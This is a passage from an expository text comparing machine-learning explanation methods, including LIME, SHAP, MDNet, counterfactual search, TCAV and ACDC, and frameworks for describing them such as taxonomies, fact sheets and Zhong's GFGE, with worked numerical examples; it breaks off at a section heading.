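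*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shares this pragmatism, but points out that a test of usefulness can also produce a spurious result without a suitable comparison and a measure of uncertainty. Suppose the company's probe finds 92 per cent of the angry emails, and a probe on a random network finds 91 per cent. The probe is useful, but the model's training has added almost nothing to its accuracy, and a simple word count might work as well.

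Joshi and colleagues set a stricter standard. They argue that success on a test task is informative about other tasks only if it rules out internal explanations that would pass the test but fail elsewhere. They mention that probes built on SAEs have failed when the data changed. This is a serious concern for anyone who can't test a method under the conditions where it will be used. The company can at least try its probe on new kinds of email and see whether it still works, which doesn't require a unique explanation.

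Joshi and colleagues suggest that different uses require different degrees of identification. A classifier needs only a description of the activations that keeps the two classes linearly separable, even if it mixes up the individual concepts. Steering may require isolating the group of directions that carries a concept, and editing a piece of knowledge requires identifying the individual elements. With the two switches, someone who wants the lamp to follow *X* can keep either switch and ignore the other, but someone who must keep the lamp off needs to know about both.

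## LIME, SHAP and MDNet described in the same terms

Palacio and colleagues apply their three questions to LIME, SHAP and MDNet, the network that writes reports on images of bladder tissue. These methods look hard to compare because LIME and SHAP work for almost any model, while MDNet explains only its own predictions.

### How MDNet attaches a map to each word

Zhang and colleagues built MDNet with 1,000 images from 32 patients. For each image, a pathologist described five features of the cells, such as how crowded they were, and then chose one of four conclusions: normal, low-grade, high-grade or insufficient information. Four other doctors wrote their own versions of each description.

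MDNet has an image part and a language part. The image part turns a picture into 512 grids of activations, each 14 by 14, so each of the 196 locations has 512 activations. The language part is an LSTM, a network that writes one word at a time and keeps a running internal state. MDNet produces each word in four steps.

1. At each location, it multiplies the 512 activations by the weights it uses to recognise the diagnosis, and adds up the results. This gives 196 numbers, *c*.
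2. It combines *c* with the LSTM's current state *h*: *a* = softmax(*W*₁ tanh(*W*₂*h* + *c*)). *W*₁ and *W*₂ are learned tables of weights, tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1, and softmax turns the results into 196 positive weights that add up to 1.
3. It averages the activations over all locations, using the weights in *a*.
4. The LSTM uses this average, the previous word and its own state to choose the next word.

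The weights in *a* form the word's heatmap. If there were only three locations, with scores of 2, 1 and 0 before the softmax, their weights would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Because the weights always add up to 1, even a word like "the" has a full unit of weight distributed over the image.

Nobody marked regions in the training images. Zhang and colleagues found that the usual attention mechanism often highlighted most of the image, so they also trained the weights in the first step to predict the pathologist's conclusion, which made the heatmaps more concentrated. MDNet's reports gave the right conclusion 78.4 per cent of the time, against 72.6 to 74.4 per cent for standard image-captioning systems. Wrong reports also come with heatmaps, so a heatmap is not evidence that a word is correct.

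### The comparison

Palacio and colleagues' comparison looks like this in simpler words:

| | LIME | SHAP | MDNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | The input and the model's prediction | The input and the model's prediction | The model's activations |
| Target | Weights of a linear model | Weights of a linear model | A grid of attention weights for each word |
| Procedure | Alter the input, query the model, fit a surrogate | Alter the input, query the model, fit the only surrogate with SHAP's properties | Train the attention module implicitly, then compute the grids from the activations and the LSTM's state |
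| Causal meaning | None | None | None |
| Non-causal meaning | The local influence of features sampled from a marginal distribution | The approximate average contribution of a feature to the prediction | The model's approximate attention while it generates a word |

Palacio and colleagues conclude that MDNet's output is easier to trace than LIME's or SHAP's, because one can follow the calculation from the image through the activations to the grid. LIME and SHAP weights have no comparable link to an internal state. The results also differ in scope. LIME's weights hold only near the original input, SHAP values can be combined over many inputs to describe the model's overall behavior, and each MDNet map applies to one word in one report.

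MDNet's attention weights affect the word the LSTM writes, but the LSTM also receives a summary of the whole image before it writes anything. This summary does not pass through the attention weights, so information from a dark part of the attention map can still affect the word.

None of the three methods is interpreted causally. This is too strict for LIME and interventional SHAP, but reasonable for MDNet as long as nobody has intervened on its attention weights or images.

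### Checking the entries against the original papers

The source entry for LIME is too short. LIME also needs a classifier it can query many times, a description of the input in recognisable parts, a similarity measure and a limit on the explanation's length. With 5,000 altered inputs, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction by a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) in less than three seconds on a laptop. Explaining a prediction by a large image network took about ten minutes. Palacio and colleagues include the queries under procedure, but someone who read only the source row might think one saved prediction was enough.

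SHAP is really a family of methods. Lundberg and Lee describe two ways to estimate SHAP values for any model and four for particular types of model. For a linear model with independent features, they use a simple formula:

φᵢ = *w*ᵢ × (*x*ᵢ − average of *x*ᵢ)

If income has a weight of 2 in a linear model and an applicant's income is 1 above the average, its SHAP value is 2. This calculation uses the model's weights and doesn't require altered inputs. Another version, Deep SHAP, passes scores back through the layers of a neural network. The entries for SHAP therefore apply only to the versions that work for any model, and even these need data to average over the absent features.

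For MDNet, Palacio and colleagues list only activations as the source in their table but add the input image in their text. The table is closer to the formula, which uses the image only through the activations. But the source row should also include the LSTM's state, which they mention only under procedure. Within one report, the activations from the image are the same for every word, so only the state can make two words' maps differ.

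MDNet also produces outputs that the target row omits. One is the text of the report, as Palacio and colleagues acknowledge outside the table. Another is a heatmap for the conclusion as a whole, formed by the 196 numbers from the first step. Zhang and colleagues compared this heatmap with the pathologist's drawings and judged the match by eye. Their evidence for the word maps is even weaker, since they just call these maps "fairly encouraging" in light of pathologists' observations.

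The word "implicitly" in the procedure row is also misleading, because Zhang and colleagues use "implicit" for the older attention mechanism and contrast it with their own explicit training on the conclusions. The word does fit in one sense, since nobody specified where the network should look.

Palacio and colleagues describe LIME as sampling features from a marginal distribution, which means drawing each feature's values from the data without regard to the other features. But in the original experiments, LIME deletes words or greys out patches of an image. Sampling from the data better describes how Lundberg and Lee approximate SHAP values.

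LIME can also give a global view of a model, although Palacio and colleagues mention this only for SHAP. Ribeiro and colleagues' extension, SP-LIME, scores each feature by its weight in explanations across a dataset, then selects a few examples that together cover the most important features.

"Why Should I Trust You?" reports an experiment in which people saw explanations from two classifiers of posts about atheism and Christianity, one trained on the original data and one on cleaned data. The original classifier did better on held-out posts, but on pages from other websites it was right 57.3 per cent of the time, compared with 69.0 per cent for the cleaned version. People were better at choosing the classifier that did better on the websites when SP-LIME selected the examples than when the examples were random.

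### Almost the same entries, opposite signs

The columns for LIME and SHAP are nearly identical, but the two methods can differ even on whether a feature raises or lowers a score. Lundberg and Lee use a sickness score that is 5 if a patient has only a fever or only a cough, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 otherwise. For a patient with both, adding the fever first raises the score by 5, and adding it after the cough lowers the score by 3. The average is +1, so each symptom gets a SHAP value of +1.

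LIME also gives each symptom a score of +1 if its linear fit includes a constant and weights all four cases equally. But if the fit concentrates on the cases closest to the patient's, the scores approach −3, so fever appears to count against sickness.

Lundberg and Lee asked 30 people to divide the credit for the score between the symptoms. The most common answer agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME. Lundberg and Lee assume that a good explanation matches what people who understand the model would say, which is sensible for dividing credit. But someone who wants to know what the score would be without the cough needs the −3, because the score would rise from 2 to 5.

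### A counterfactual search

Other methods can be described with the same four elements. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, search for an altered input *x*′ that gives a desired output *y*′ and stays close to the original input *x*. The search minimises

λ × (*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

The first term penalizes missing the desired output, and *d* is the distance from the original input. The search increases λ until the output is close enough to *y*′. Despite the paper's title, the search algorithm uses gradients, although one could estimate them from queries.

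The result depends heavily on how one measures distance. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, their score on the LSAT entrance exam and their race. For one black student with a grade average of 3.3 and an LSAT score of 28, the network predicted a below-average result. The search for an average prediction gave three answers:

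- With squared changes as the distance, the student would need a grade average of 5.3 and an LSAT score of 28.9, and would have to be white.
- With squared changes scaled by how much each feature varies, the answer was a grade average of 3.4, an LSAT score of 33.4 and being white.
- With absolute changes scaled in a similar way, the grade average stayed at 3.3, the LSAT score rose to 33.5, and the student again had to be white.

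The first answer includes a grade average outside the expected range. Wachter and colleagues recommend the third distance because it tends to change few features, which makes the result easier to communicate.

The answers are evidence that race affected this student's prediction. For white students, the recommended search on the same network changed only the LSAT score. Wachter and colleagues therefore warn that a feature may matter even if a counterfactual leaves it unchanged.

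They use no causal model of the world and treat the features as independent. In another example, the search finds the insulin level at which a model would give a woman a diabetes risk score of about 0.5, but this result describes the model's score, not her health.

### TCAV

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) measures how sensitive a network's score for a class is to a concept that a person has chosen. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of how sensitive the zebra score is to stripes. A user collects pictures of striped things and some random pictures, runs both sets through the network, and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations at one layer. The concept activation vector *v* is the direction from the random pictures' activations towards those of the striped pictures.

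For each picture of a zebra, TCAV calculates how the zebra score would change if the activations moved slightly in this direction:

*S* = (gradient of the zebra score with respect to the activations) · *v*

Suppose the layer has only two activations and *v* is (0.6, 0.8). A picture with a gradient of (2, −1) has a sensitivity *S* of 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, while one with a gradient of (1, −1) has a sensitivity of −0.2. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures with a positive *S*. If *S* is 0.01 for 90 pictures and −5 for 10, the score is 0.9, because it doesn't depend on the size of the effect.

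Even a random set of pictures produces a direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5. This removed some misleading results, such as high scores for "dotted" in zebra pictures. But a direction that passes the test may still not correspond neatly to the concept. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) shows that concept vectors can be inconsistent across layers, mixed up with other concepts, and dependent on where the concept appears in the image.

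Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV where they knew roughly what the network had used. They trained four networks on captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, varying how reliable the captions were for each network. They then removed the captions to see how much each network depended on the pictures. The TCAV scores closely matched the results. When 50 people used heatmaps to judge whether the picture or the caption mattered more to the network, they were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

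This is good evidence that the heatmaps were hard to read in this case. It is weaker evidence for comparing the methods, because the researchers read the TCAV scores themselves instead of asking the 50 people to use them.

TCAV showed that a network was sensitive, when grading mild diabetic eye disease, to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a more severe grade. The network often rated mild cases as moderate, so this sensitivity is a plausible source of its errors. Newer diagnosis networks can build clinical concepts into the prediction itself, as *DCG-Net* (Dagnaw, Yin and colleagues, 2026) does for white blood cells and skin lesions. TCAV can instead test a concept that nobody considered when the network was trained.

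### Circuit discovery

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) presents ACDC, an algorithm that automates part of the search for circuits. One example is the prompt "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small continues with a number above 17. Researchers supply a set of such prompts and a set of corrupted prompts in which the behaviour is absent, decide which components to treat as units, and set a threshold τ.

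ACDC starts at the output and works backwards through the network. For each connection, it replaces the signal from the normal prompt with the signal from the corrupted one, and measures how much further the predictions move from those of the full network. If the increase is less than τ, ACDC permanently removes the connection from the circuit. With a τ of 0.1, it would remove a connection if the increase were 0.02 and keep it if the increase were 0.2.

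The order in which ACDC tests connections can affect which ones it keeps. If two connections are interchangeable, like the lamp's two switches, it removes the first one it tests and keeps the second. Conmy and colleagues report one experiment in which the order affected the result.

For the task with the years, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. It also recovered all five component types in their circuit. Other results depended strongly on the corrupted prompts and on how Conmy and colleagues measured performance. On two tiny networks built to carry out known algorithms, ACDC did poorly with corrupted prompts but recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced signals with zeros.

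ACDC also tends to miss components that work against a behaviour, such as the negative name movers in the GPT-2 circuit for names. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) therefore overstates the result when it says that ACDC rediscovered "complete circuits" for both tasks "without human intervention". People also choose the prompts, and they have to work out what each component does because ACDC outputs only an unlabelled graph of connections.

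### Three more columns

The following entries apply Palacio and colleagues' questions to LIME, SHAP and MDNet, a comparison they did not make themselves. The entries include only the narrower causal claims that the evidence supports.

| | Counterfactual search | TCAV | Circuit discovery (ACDC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | An input, a desired output, predictions, gradients and a distance measure | Examples of a concept, random examples, inputs from one class, and activations and gradients at one layer | Normal and corrupted prompts, and the network's activations and predictions |
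| Target | An altered input | The share of a class's inputs for which the concept direction raises the score | A set of connections |
| Procedure | Search for a nearby input with the desired output | Find a direction for the concept, then calculate the score's sensitivity to it | Replace signals one connection at a time and remove connections with little effect |
| Causal status | Causal for the effect of entering the new values, but not for changes in the world | Causal for a tiny change along the direction; only an association links the direction to the concept | Causal for replacing these signals on the tested prompts, but not proof of a unique circuit |

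The table shows more clearly how much each method depends on human choices. The distance measure can change the advice a student gets, the example pictures define what "striped" means, and the corrupted prompts affect which connections are kept. LIME also requires someone to choose how to divide the input into parts and how to measure similarity, so its source entry should list those choices.

Access to a model's internals does not settle an explanation's causal status. Anyone can confirm a counterfactual with a single query to the model, without access to its internals. TCAV uses the model's activations, but its result still depends on whether the direction it finds represents the intended concept, such as stripes.

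The table still hides the settings that can reverse a result, like the width of LIME's neighbourhood. It has no place for test results either, so a method that researchers have checked against a known answer looks the same as one they have judged by eye. Two other omissions are the thing explained and the audience:

| Method | What it explains | Main audience |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | One prediction, or a model through selected predictions | People deciding whether to trust a model |
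| SHAP | One prediction | People who use or improve a model |
| MDNet | The words and conclusion of one report | Doctors |
| Counterfactual search | One decision | The person affected by it |
| TCAV | A network's scores for one class | Analysts and experts in the subject, such as doctors |
| ACDC | One behaviour on a set of prompts | Interpretability researchers |

What a successful test shows depends on who took part. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier that recognised wolves by the snow in the background. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 12 of 27 graduate students mentioned snow as a possible feature, and afterwards 25 did. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3. All 27 students had taken a graduate course in machine learning, so the result may not hold for patients or loan applicants.

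Two methods' outputs can disagree only if they explain the same thing. Palacio and colleagues recommend comparing outputs with outputs and interpretations with interpretations. For example, a LIME heatmap for MDNet's conclusion could highlight different regions from MDNet's own heatmap for the word "crowding" without contradicting it, because the first explains the diagnosis and the second explains a word. MDNet's map for the conclusion would be a better match for LIME's, but LIME would still measure the effect of greying out a patch, while MDNet's map would show a weighted sum of activations at each location.

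## Other proposals for describing methods in common

Besides Palacio and colleagues' three questions, researchers have proposed other schemes for describing explanation methods in common terms. These schemes differ mainly in how much their users have to write down. Some need only a few labels per method, while others need a separate record for each claim in an explanation, or a list of questions the explanation should answer.

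### Taxonomies

A taxonomy sorts methods into categories, so its users only have to choose labels. Most taxonomies of explanation methods share three distinctions. Local methods explain one prediction, while global methods explain the whole model. Ante-hoc, or intrinsic, explanations come from models that people can understand directly, such as short lists of rules, while post-hoc methods explain a model after training. Post-hoc methods are either model-specific, working only for certain types of model, or model-agnostic, working for any type.

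The labels help with a first selection. For example, a bank that buys a credit model and can only query it can rule out methods that need gradients. But the distinctions allow only six combinations, because only post-hoc methods can be model-specific or model-agnostic. LIME and KernelSHAP are both local, post-hoc and model-agnostic, yet they can give different weights for the same applicant.

*A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* (Speith, 2022) covers eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 and identifies four ways to build a taxonomy. Some taxonomies sort methods by how they extract information from a model, such as by altering inputs or using gradients. Others sort them by result, such as feature importance, a surrogate or an example. A third group treats distinctions like local versus global as separate dimensions, and the rest mix all three approaches.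 The mixed taxonomies often list "simplification", "feature relevance", "visual" and "local" side by side, as if each method belonged to only one of them. LIME plausibly belongs to all four, since it fits a simpler model, weights features, can display the weights as an image and explains a single prediction.

Authors also classify the same method differently when their categories are similar. Speith reports that McDermid and colleagues list DeepLIFT as perturbation-based and integrated gradients as gradient-based. Samek and Müller do nearly the reverse, listing integrated gradients under local perturbations and DeepLIFT under methods that exploit the model's structure. Both labels make sense for integrated gradients, which averages gradients over scaled versions of the input. The scaling is a perturbation and the gradients depend on the model's structure, so a single label describes only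 one of the two steps.

In *Shortcomings of Interpretability Taxonomies for Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard (2022) examined ten taxonomies and found every one redundant, incomplete or inconsistent.

- Carvalho and colleagues have one dimension for intrinsic and post-hoc methods and another for "in-model" and "post-model" methods, which is redundant because it draws the same line under other names.
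- Atanasova and colleagues divide methods into gradient-based, perturbation-based and simplification-based ones. This is incomplete because it has no place for methods that display attention weights.
- Chen and colleagues treat approximating a model and attributing importance to features as alternatives, which is inconsistent because LIME does both.

Søgaard also objects to the term "post-hoc", which means "after the prediction" for a heatmap but "after training" for a probe. If researchers trained a probe together with the model during the last round of training, it would be unclear which label applied. Four of the six methods that appeared in more than one of the ten taxonomies had conflicting classifications. Six methods are too few to estimate how common such conflicts are, but Speith's review gives similar examples.

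Speith and Søgaard propose nearly opposite remedies. Speith combines the approaches into one taxonomy, with dimensions for how a method works, its result and its output format. A method can have several entries in the same dimension, so LIME can be both a surrogate and a feature attribution. Søgaard keeps only two dimensions, which are whether a method is local or global and whether it relies on forward or backward passes through the network. He leaves out output format because LIME's results, for instance, could appear as coefficients, rules, text or pictures.

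That is a good reason to ignore how a result is displayed, but not to ignore what kind of result it is, because changing the format doesn't turn an attribution into a counterfactual. Speith's taxonomy handles this better because it separates the result from its format, but LIME and KernelSHAP could still have the same entries in it.

Søgaard calls a method "global" if it fits parameters to a sample of data. TCAV is global by this definition because it learns its concept direction from example pictures. LIME is a borderline case because it also fits parameters, but to altered copies of a single input. Søgaard classifies it as local, presumably because it needs only one real input.

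A larger taxonomy can reduce the gaps. Schwalbe and Finzel (2023), in *A comprehensive taxonomy for explainable artificial intelligence*, merged the categories from more than 50 surveys. They distinguish the explanandum (what is to be explained), the "explanator" that provides the explanation and the "explainee" who receives it. But they deliberately leave out the analysis of particular uses, including the explainee's background.

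### Fact sheets

*Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) proposes a long form instead of a small set of categories. Speith counts more than 30 attributes in the form, and Sokol's *Taxonomy of Explainable ML* summarises it as five groups of requirements. The LIME entries below are an illustration based on findings from earlier sections.

| Group | What it covers | Possible entry for LIME |
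|---|---|---|
| Functional | Requirements of the algorithm | Someone must be able to query the model thousands of times |
| Usability | Properties that matter to users | The user can limit the number of features |
| Operational | The setting in which people use it | Explaining one prediction by a large image network took about ten minutes on a laptop |
| Safety | Robustness and security | Specially built models can fool it |
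| Validation | Tests of the method | After seeing explanations, 25 of 27 students mentioned snow as a feature, compared with 12 before |

Sokol suggests that researchers use the form as a worksheet while they design a method, engineers use it to compare methods, and auditors use it as a checklist. Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, has worked on a similar template for software, which it describes in *Making it easier to compare the tools for explainable AI*.

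Speith objects that such a long list no longer gives an overview, although he acknowledges that Sokol and Flach did not set out to build a taxonomy. The long form does have room for weaknesses and test results, unlike Palacio and colleagues' table. However, a sheet about LIME in general cannot show which neighbourhood width somebody used for one applicant, so that information has to accompany the individual explanation.

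### A record for every claim

Zhong's General Framework for Generating Explanations (GFGE), published in October 2026, describes how to produce a particular explanation. Its users first state the question, the audience and the context. The question consists of a type (such as "why", "what if" or "how to"), a target, a contrast and any constraints. For the refused loan applicant, the type might be "how to", with the refusal as the target and an approval as the contrast. The context includes the allowed changes and assumptions about the subject, such as that nobody can lower their age.

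Users then divide the work into operations and give each one of five roles.

| Role | What belongs to it | Example from the loan network |
|---|---|---|
| Data interpretation | The meaning of features, how they are measured and which changes are feasible | Income is in tens of thousands of euros |
| Model interpretation | Directly reading something the model uses for its predictions | Debt has a weight of −1 in *h* |
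| Output interpretation | Recording the model's predictions, including those for altered inputs | The applicant's score is −1 |
| Post-hoc analysis | Additional work, such as an attribution, a surrogate or a search | The Shapley values are 2 for income and −1 for debt |
| Aggregation | Selecting, ordering and wording claims that are already on record | "Your income raised your score, and your debt lowered it" |

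The roles apply to operations, so one method can have several roles. Zhong splits a method into operations wherever the origin of its information changes. For example, one counterfactual method for random forests reads the leaves of the decision trees (model interpretation), searches the regions that the leaves define (post-hoc analysis) and checks the forest's prediction for each candidate (output interpretation). Roles can repeat and occur in any order, and a diagram shows which operations use the results of others.

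Each claim gets a record with seven entries: its source, the operation that produced it, the claim itself, the earlier claims it builds on, its scope, its assumptions and its limitations. If the question requires evidence that nobody has, users must mark the gap as unresolved. They may skip a role only if the question does not need it.

Aggregation is not allowed to add claims. Suppose a language model turns the bank's findings into a letter and adds that the applicant's job is insecure. Before the letter could include this claim, someone would have to record it as a candidate claim and find evidence for it in one of the other four roles.

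Zhong also uses "interpretation" more broadly than Palacio and colleagues, who apply it to the meaning of a method's output. In GFGE, an analyst interprets the evidence before giving an account of it, and the recipient then interprets the account, possibly differently. The role names refer only to operations, so completing "data interpretation" does not mean anyone has understood the data.

### A counterfactual search guided by SHAP

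GFGE is most useful for methods that combine several techniques. Zhong's example is a recommendation system that calculates Shapley values to find the features that most influence the current recommendation. It then searches for an altered input that would produce a different recommendation, changing those features first. A taxonomy might call this method an attribution or a counterfactual. Zhong codes the Shapley calculation and the search as post-hoc analysis, the limits on possible changes as data interpretation, the checking of candidates as output interpretation, and the combining of findings as aggregation.

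The same kind of search works for the loan applicant with an income of 3 and a debt of 4. If a missing figure counts as 0, the Shapley values are 2 for income and −1 for debt, so the search changes income first. A shortened record could look like this:

| | Role | Claim | Builds on | Assumption or limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data interpretation | Income and debt can both change | – | Nobody has checked this for the applicant |
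| 2 | Output interpretation | The current score is −1 | – | Applies to these figures only |
| 3 | Post-hoc analysis | Income has a value of 2 and debt of −1 | 2 and further queries | A missing figure counts as 0 |
| 4 | Post-hoc analysis | An income of 4 is worth testing | 1, 3 | The search changes the feature with the largest value first |
| 5 | Output interpretation | With an income of 4 and a debt of 4, the score is 0 | 4 | Applies to the figures on the form |
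| 6 | Aggregation | "With an income of 4, the bank would have approved your loan" | 2, 5 | Other changes may also work |

The "builds on" column shows how much each claim depends on the Shapley values. Suppose the developers had replaced missing figures with an average applicant's income of 3 and debt of 2. The Shapley values would have been 0 for income and −1 for debt, so the search would have started with debt and found that a debt of 2 is enough. The claim that an income of 4 leads to approval would still be true, because a query confirmed it. But the different assumption about missing figures would have changed the advice the applicant received.

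The record also doesn't show whether the applicant can earn another 10,000 euros. Claim 5 is a complete answer if the applicant only asks what the model would do with a higher income, but explaining how to get the loan requires this information too. Zhong would mark this as unresolved, even though the record includes every step of the search.

### Zhong's audit of three methods

Zhong coded three existing methods and compared the results with two other frameworks: Schwalbe and Finzel's taxonomy and a 2024 roadmap by Wang, Huang and Yao. The roadmap links methods to the people who need explanations, the questions those people ask and the stage of a system's life.

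CBM-zero connects a trained model's predictions to concepts through a mapping that also works in reverse. The taxonomy classifies it as concept-based. In GFGE, building the mapping is post-hoc analysis, and reading how the concepts lead to predictions in the converted model is model interpretation. Users therefore have to state whether an explanation describes the original model or the converted one. Whether the concepts mean what people think they mean remains an open question.

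ReCalX, by Decker and colleagues, corrects a model's probabilities on altered inputs. The taxonomy can record it as a perturbation method whose reliability matters, and the roadmap can link it to debugging. GFGE adds the order of the steps (collect scores, check and adjust them, recalculate the explanation) and flags attributions that lack the assumption of good calibration.

FaithLM uses interventions to test a language model's written explanations and then revises them. The roadmap can connect it to a user's question. Zhong's coding also records that the revisions depend on the method's own tests rather than on reader feedback, so they don't show whether a reader understands the result.

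The audit shows some gaps, but it is weak evidence that GFGE is better than the other frameworks. It compares them on the entries that GFGE requires, such as the source of each claim and the order of operations. Zhong acknowledges that the other frameworks could be extended to include the same information. Zhong also chose the three methods for their variety and was the only coder, so the audit has no measure of agreement between coders. There was no user study. Zhong proposes a better test in which at least two independent coders apply fixed rules to unfamiliar methods.

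Such coders could easily disagree about circuits. Under Zhong's rules, reading a circuit that the model uses is model interpretation, and an intervention test is post-hoc analysis. Zhong lists the search for circuits under model interpretation and says that post-hoc analysis may then test them. But ACDC finds a circuit by replacing signals and measuring the effect, so its search is itself an intervention test.

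GFGE also doesn't specify how detailed a record must be. "Alter the input and fit a linear model" is an acceptable operation, although two people who follow it could get different numbers.

### Explanations as answers to queries

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes a more mathematical approach. Besides its experiments with random networks, the paper proposes treating every explanation as a simpler model of the system, which people can use to answer questions about it. Researchers have to specify three things:

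- the queries, including how much weight each one gets
- the admissible explanations, such as all linear classifiers or all circuits made from certain components
- a measure of error for comparing an explanation's answer with the system's actual behaviour.

The quality of an explanation *e* is its average error:

*L*(*e*) = E[ *D*(actual answer to *q*, answer to *q* according to *e*) ]

Here *q* is a query, E is the weighted average over all queries, and *D* is the measure of error. The best explanation is the admissible one with the smallest average error. If even this error is large, the problem is misspecification. If several explanations tie for the smallest error, the problem is non-identifiability, and researchers should report all of them.

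For a sentiment probe, each query consists of the activations for a film review and the question of whether the review is positive. The admissible explanations are linear classifiers, and the error is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one. A probe that classifies 920 of 1,000 reviews correctly has an average error of 0.08. No query is about what would happen if someone changed the activations, so the result is at Pearl's level of association.

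Several probes can be equally good. If two activations are always equal, a probe that gives them weights of 2 and 0 will return the same answers as one that gives them 1 and 1. Researchers can choose between the two by restricting which explanations they allow, such as by preferring the smallest sum of squared weights, which is 4 for the first probe and 2 for the second. This determines which weights they report, but it does not show which activation the model uses.

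For a circuit, the admissible explanations are parts of the network, and the queries concern the output when everything outside the circuit is switched off. The error is often the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The lamp with two switches is a simple case. Both switches follow the input, and either one is enough to light the lamp.

Suppose the input is 1 half of the time, and an explanation gets an error of 1 whenever it is wrong about the lamp. One set of queries only asks about the lamp in normal operation. A richer set gives equal weight to that query and four others, in which someone forces switch A on, A off, B on or B off. The average errors are:

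| Proposed circuit | Normal operation only | All five queries |
|---|---|---|
| Neither switch | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| A only | 0 | 0.2 |
| B only | 0 | 0.2 |
| Both switches | 0 | 0 |

The circuit with only A makes two mistakes. When someone forces A off and the input is 1, it predicts that the lamp is off, but B keeps it on. When someone forces B on and the input is 0, it also predicts that the lamp is off, but B turns it on. Each mistake occurs in half of the cases for one of the five queries, so the average error is (0.5 + 0.5) / 5 = 0.2.

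The paper recommends asking more queries in cases like this, where a system has several mechanisms that are each sufficient. When many explanations fit the same observations, as with the two probes, it instead recommends restricting which explanations are admissible.

The weights of the queries also matter. If the four interventions together had a weight of only 1 per cent, the error for A alone would fall from 0.2 to 0.0025. In a large network, researchers who sample a limited number of queries could easily miss such a difference. The scheme doesn't prevent researchers from choosing the queries and the admissible explanations so that their preferred explanation comes out best. The paper only requires them to report these choices, and suggests that they should be able to do so without necessarily writing out the mathematics.

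The scheme has a narrower scope than GFGE. The paper applies it to probes, feature attributions, concept methods and circuits, but excludes exploratory research and studies of what people understand. Its examples do not include altered inputs, prototypes or generated text. An altered input fits the scheme awkwardly, since "approved with a debt of 2" answers one query and gives no general way to answer others. Generated text can fit if someone uses it to predict the model's answers to further questions, as in Mayne and colleagues' experiments.

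### What source, target, procedure and causal status leave out

The entries in these schemes overlap with the four elements in Palacio and colleagues' approach, but they also include things that those elements lack.

| Element | Speith's combined taxonomy | Zhong's framework | Queries, admissible explanations and error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Type of input data, and whether the method needs a certain type of model | The source of each claim | Inputs, activations and outputs, with or without interventions |
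| Target | Result and output format | Each claim and the final account | The kind of explanation that is admissible |
| Procedure | How the method extracts information | The operations and their order | Any way of finding the explanation with the smallest error |
| Causal status | No entry | No separate entry, but part of a claim and its assumptions | Whether the queries only observe the system or also intervene on it |
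| Question | Only "local" or "global" | Type, target, contrast and constraints | The queries and their weights |
| Audience | No entry | Stated at the start | No entry |
| Assumptions | No entry | Listed for each claim | Partly stated through the choice of queries and admissible explanations |
| Error | No entry | Left to separate tests | The measure of error and the smallest error achieved |

Fact sheets have too many entries to fit in one column. Their functional requirements overlap with source and procedure, their usability requirements concern the audience, and their validation group can include measurements of error.

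Whether an explanation is complete depends on the question. An income of 4 is a complete answer for an applicant who asks what the model would do, but only a partial answer for one who asks how to get a loan, even though the source, target, procedure and causal status could be the same in both cases.

Zhong keeps the evidence the same for a given question and context, and lets the audience affect only which claims people receive and how those claims are worded. A bank could therefore use one record to write to both an applicant and an auditor. This is a good reason to list the audience separately from the method's description, although an applicant and an auditor will often have different questions.

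Some assumptions, such as the rule that a missing figure counts as 0, can fit under procedure if the description is detailed enough. But assumptions about the world, such as whether the applicant can change their income, have no obvious place among the four elements.

Error needs its own entry because two explanations can differ only in their error. For the bank that requires a high income and either savings or a guarantor, the best linear fit has an average squared error of 1/16 when the eight possible applicants are weighted equally. Another bank could use that fit as its credit score. The same method would then return the same weights and constant, but with an error of 0.

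## Whether a common description allows methods to be ranked

A bank choosing between two explanation methods could fill in every entry of a common description for both, from source to limitations, and still not know which one to buy. Palacio and colleagues, however, argue that a fair comparison of two methods needs common measures, which in turn need a common vocabulary. Because existing measures fit into their framework, they conclude that it allows "an apples-to-apples comparison between different explanations".

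Even if they are right, the vocabulary is only a precondition for a measure. People who agree on what "temperature" means still need a thermometer to find out which of two rooms is warmer.

Most entries in a description can't be used to rank methods because they have no order. There is no order between gradients and predictions, for example, or between rules and heatmaps. Causal status doesn't provide a general ranking either, because an associative result is sometimes more useful than a causal one, as the Shapley values were for the auditor who suspected discrimination in the divided town. A few entries, such as running time, do have an order, but ranking the bank's two methods by running time would show only which is faster.

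### Comparing like with like

Palacio and colleagues' rule of comparing outputs with outputs and interpretations with interpretations also limits which measures can be used to rank two methods. Suppose one team reports that its heatmaps change little when an image changes little, and another reports that doctors find its heatmaps easy to understand. The first result is about the output and the second is about the interpretation, so they cannot show which method is better. Palacio and colleagues suggest automatic tests mainly for outputs, which a computer can process, and tests with people for interpretations.

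The rule prevents some bad comparisons but permits others, such as comparing an attention weight with an attribution, which are both outputs. Someone who follows the rule must also decide which property to compare, because one of two heatmaps may be more stable and the other more faithful to the model.

The rule makes more sense when applied to scores, so that researchers can compare one heatmap's fidelity score with another's. Taken literally, it would exclude even the fidelity tests that produce these scores, because they check an output against the model.

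### Forty-one groups of measures

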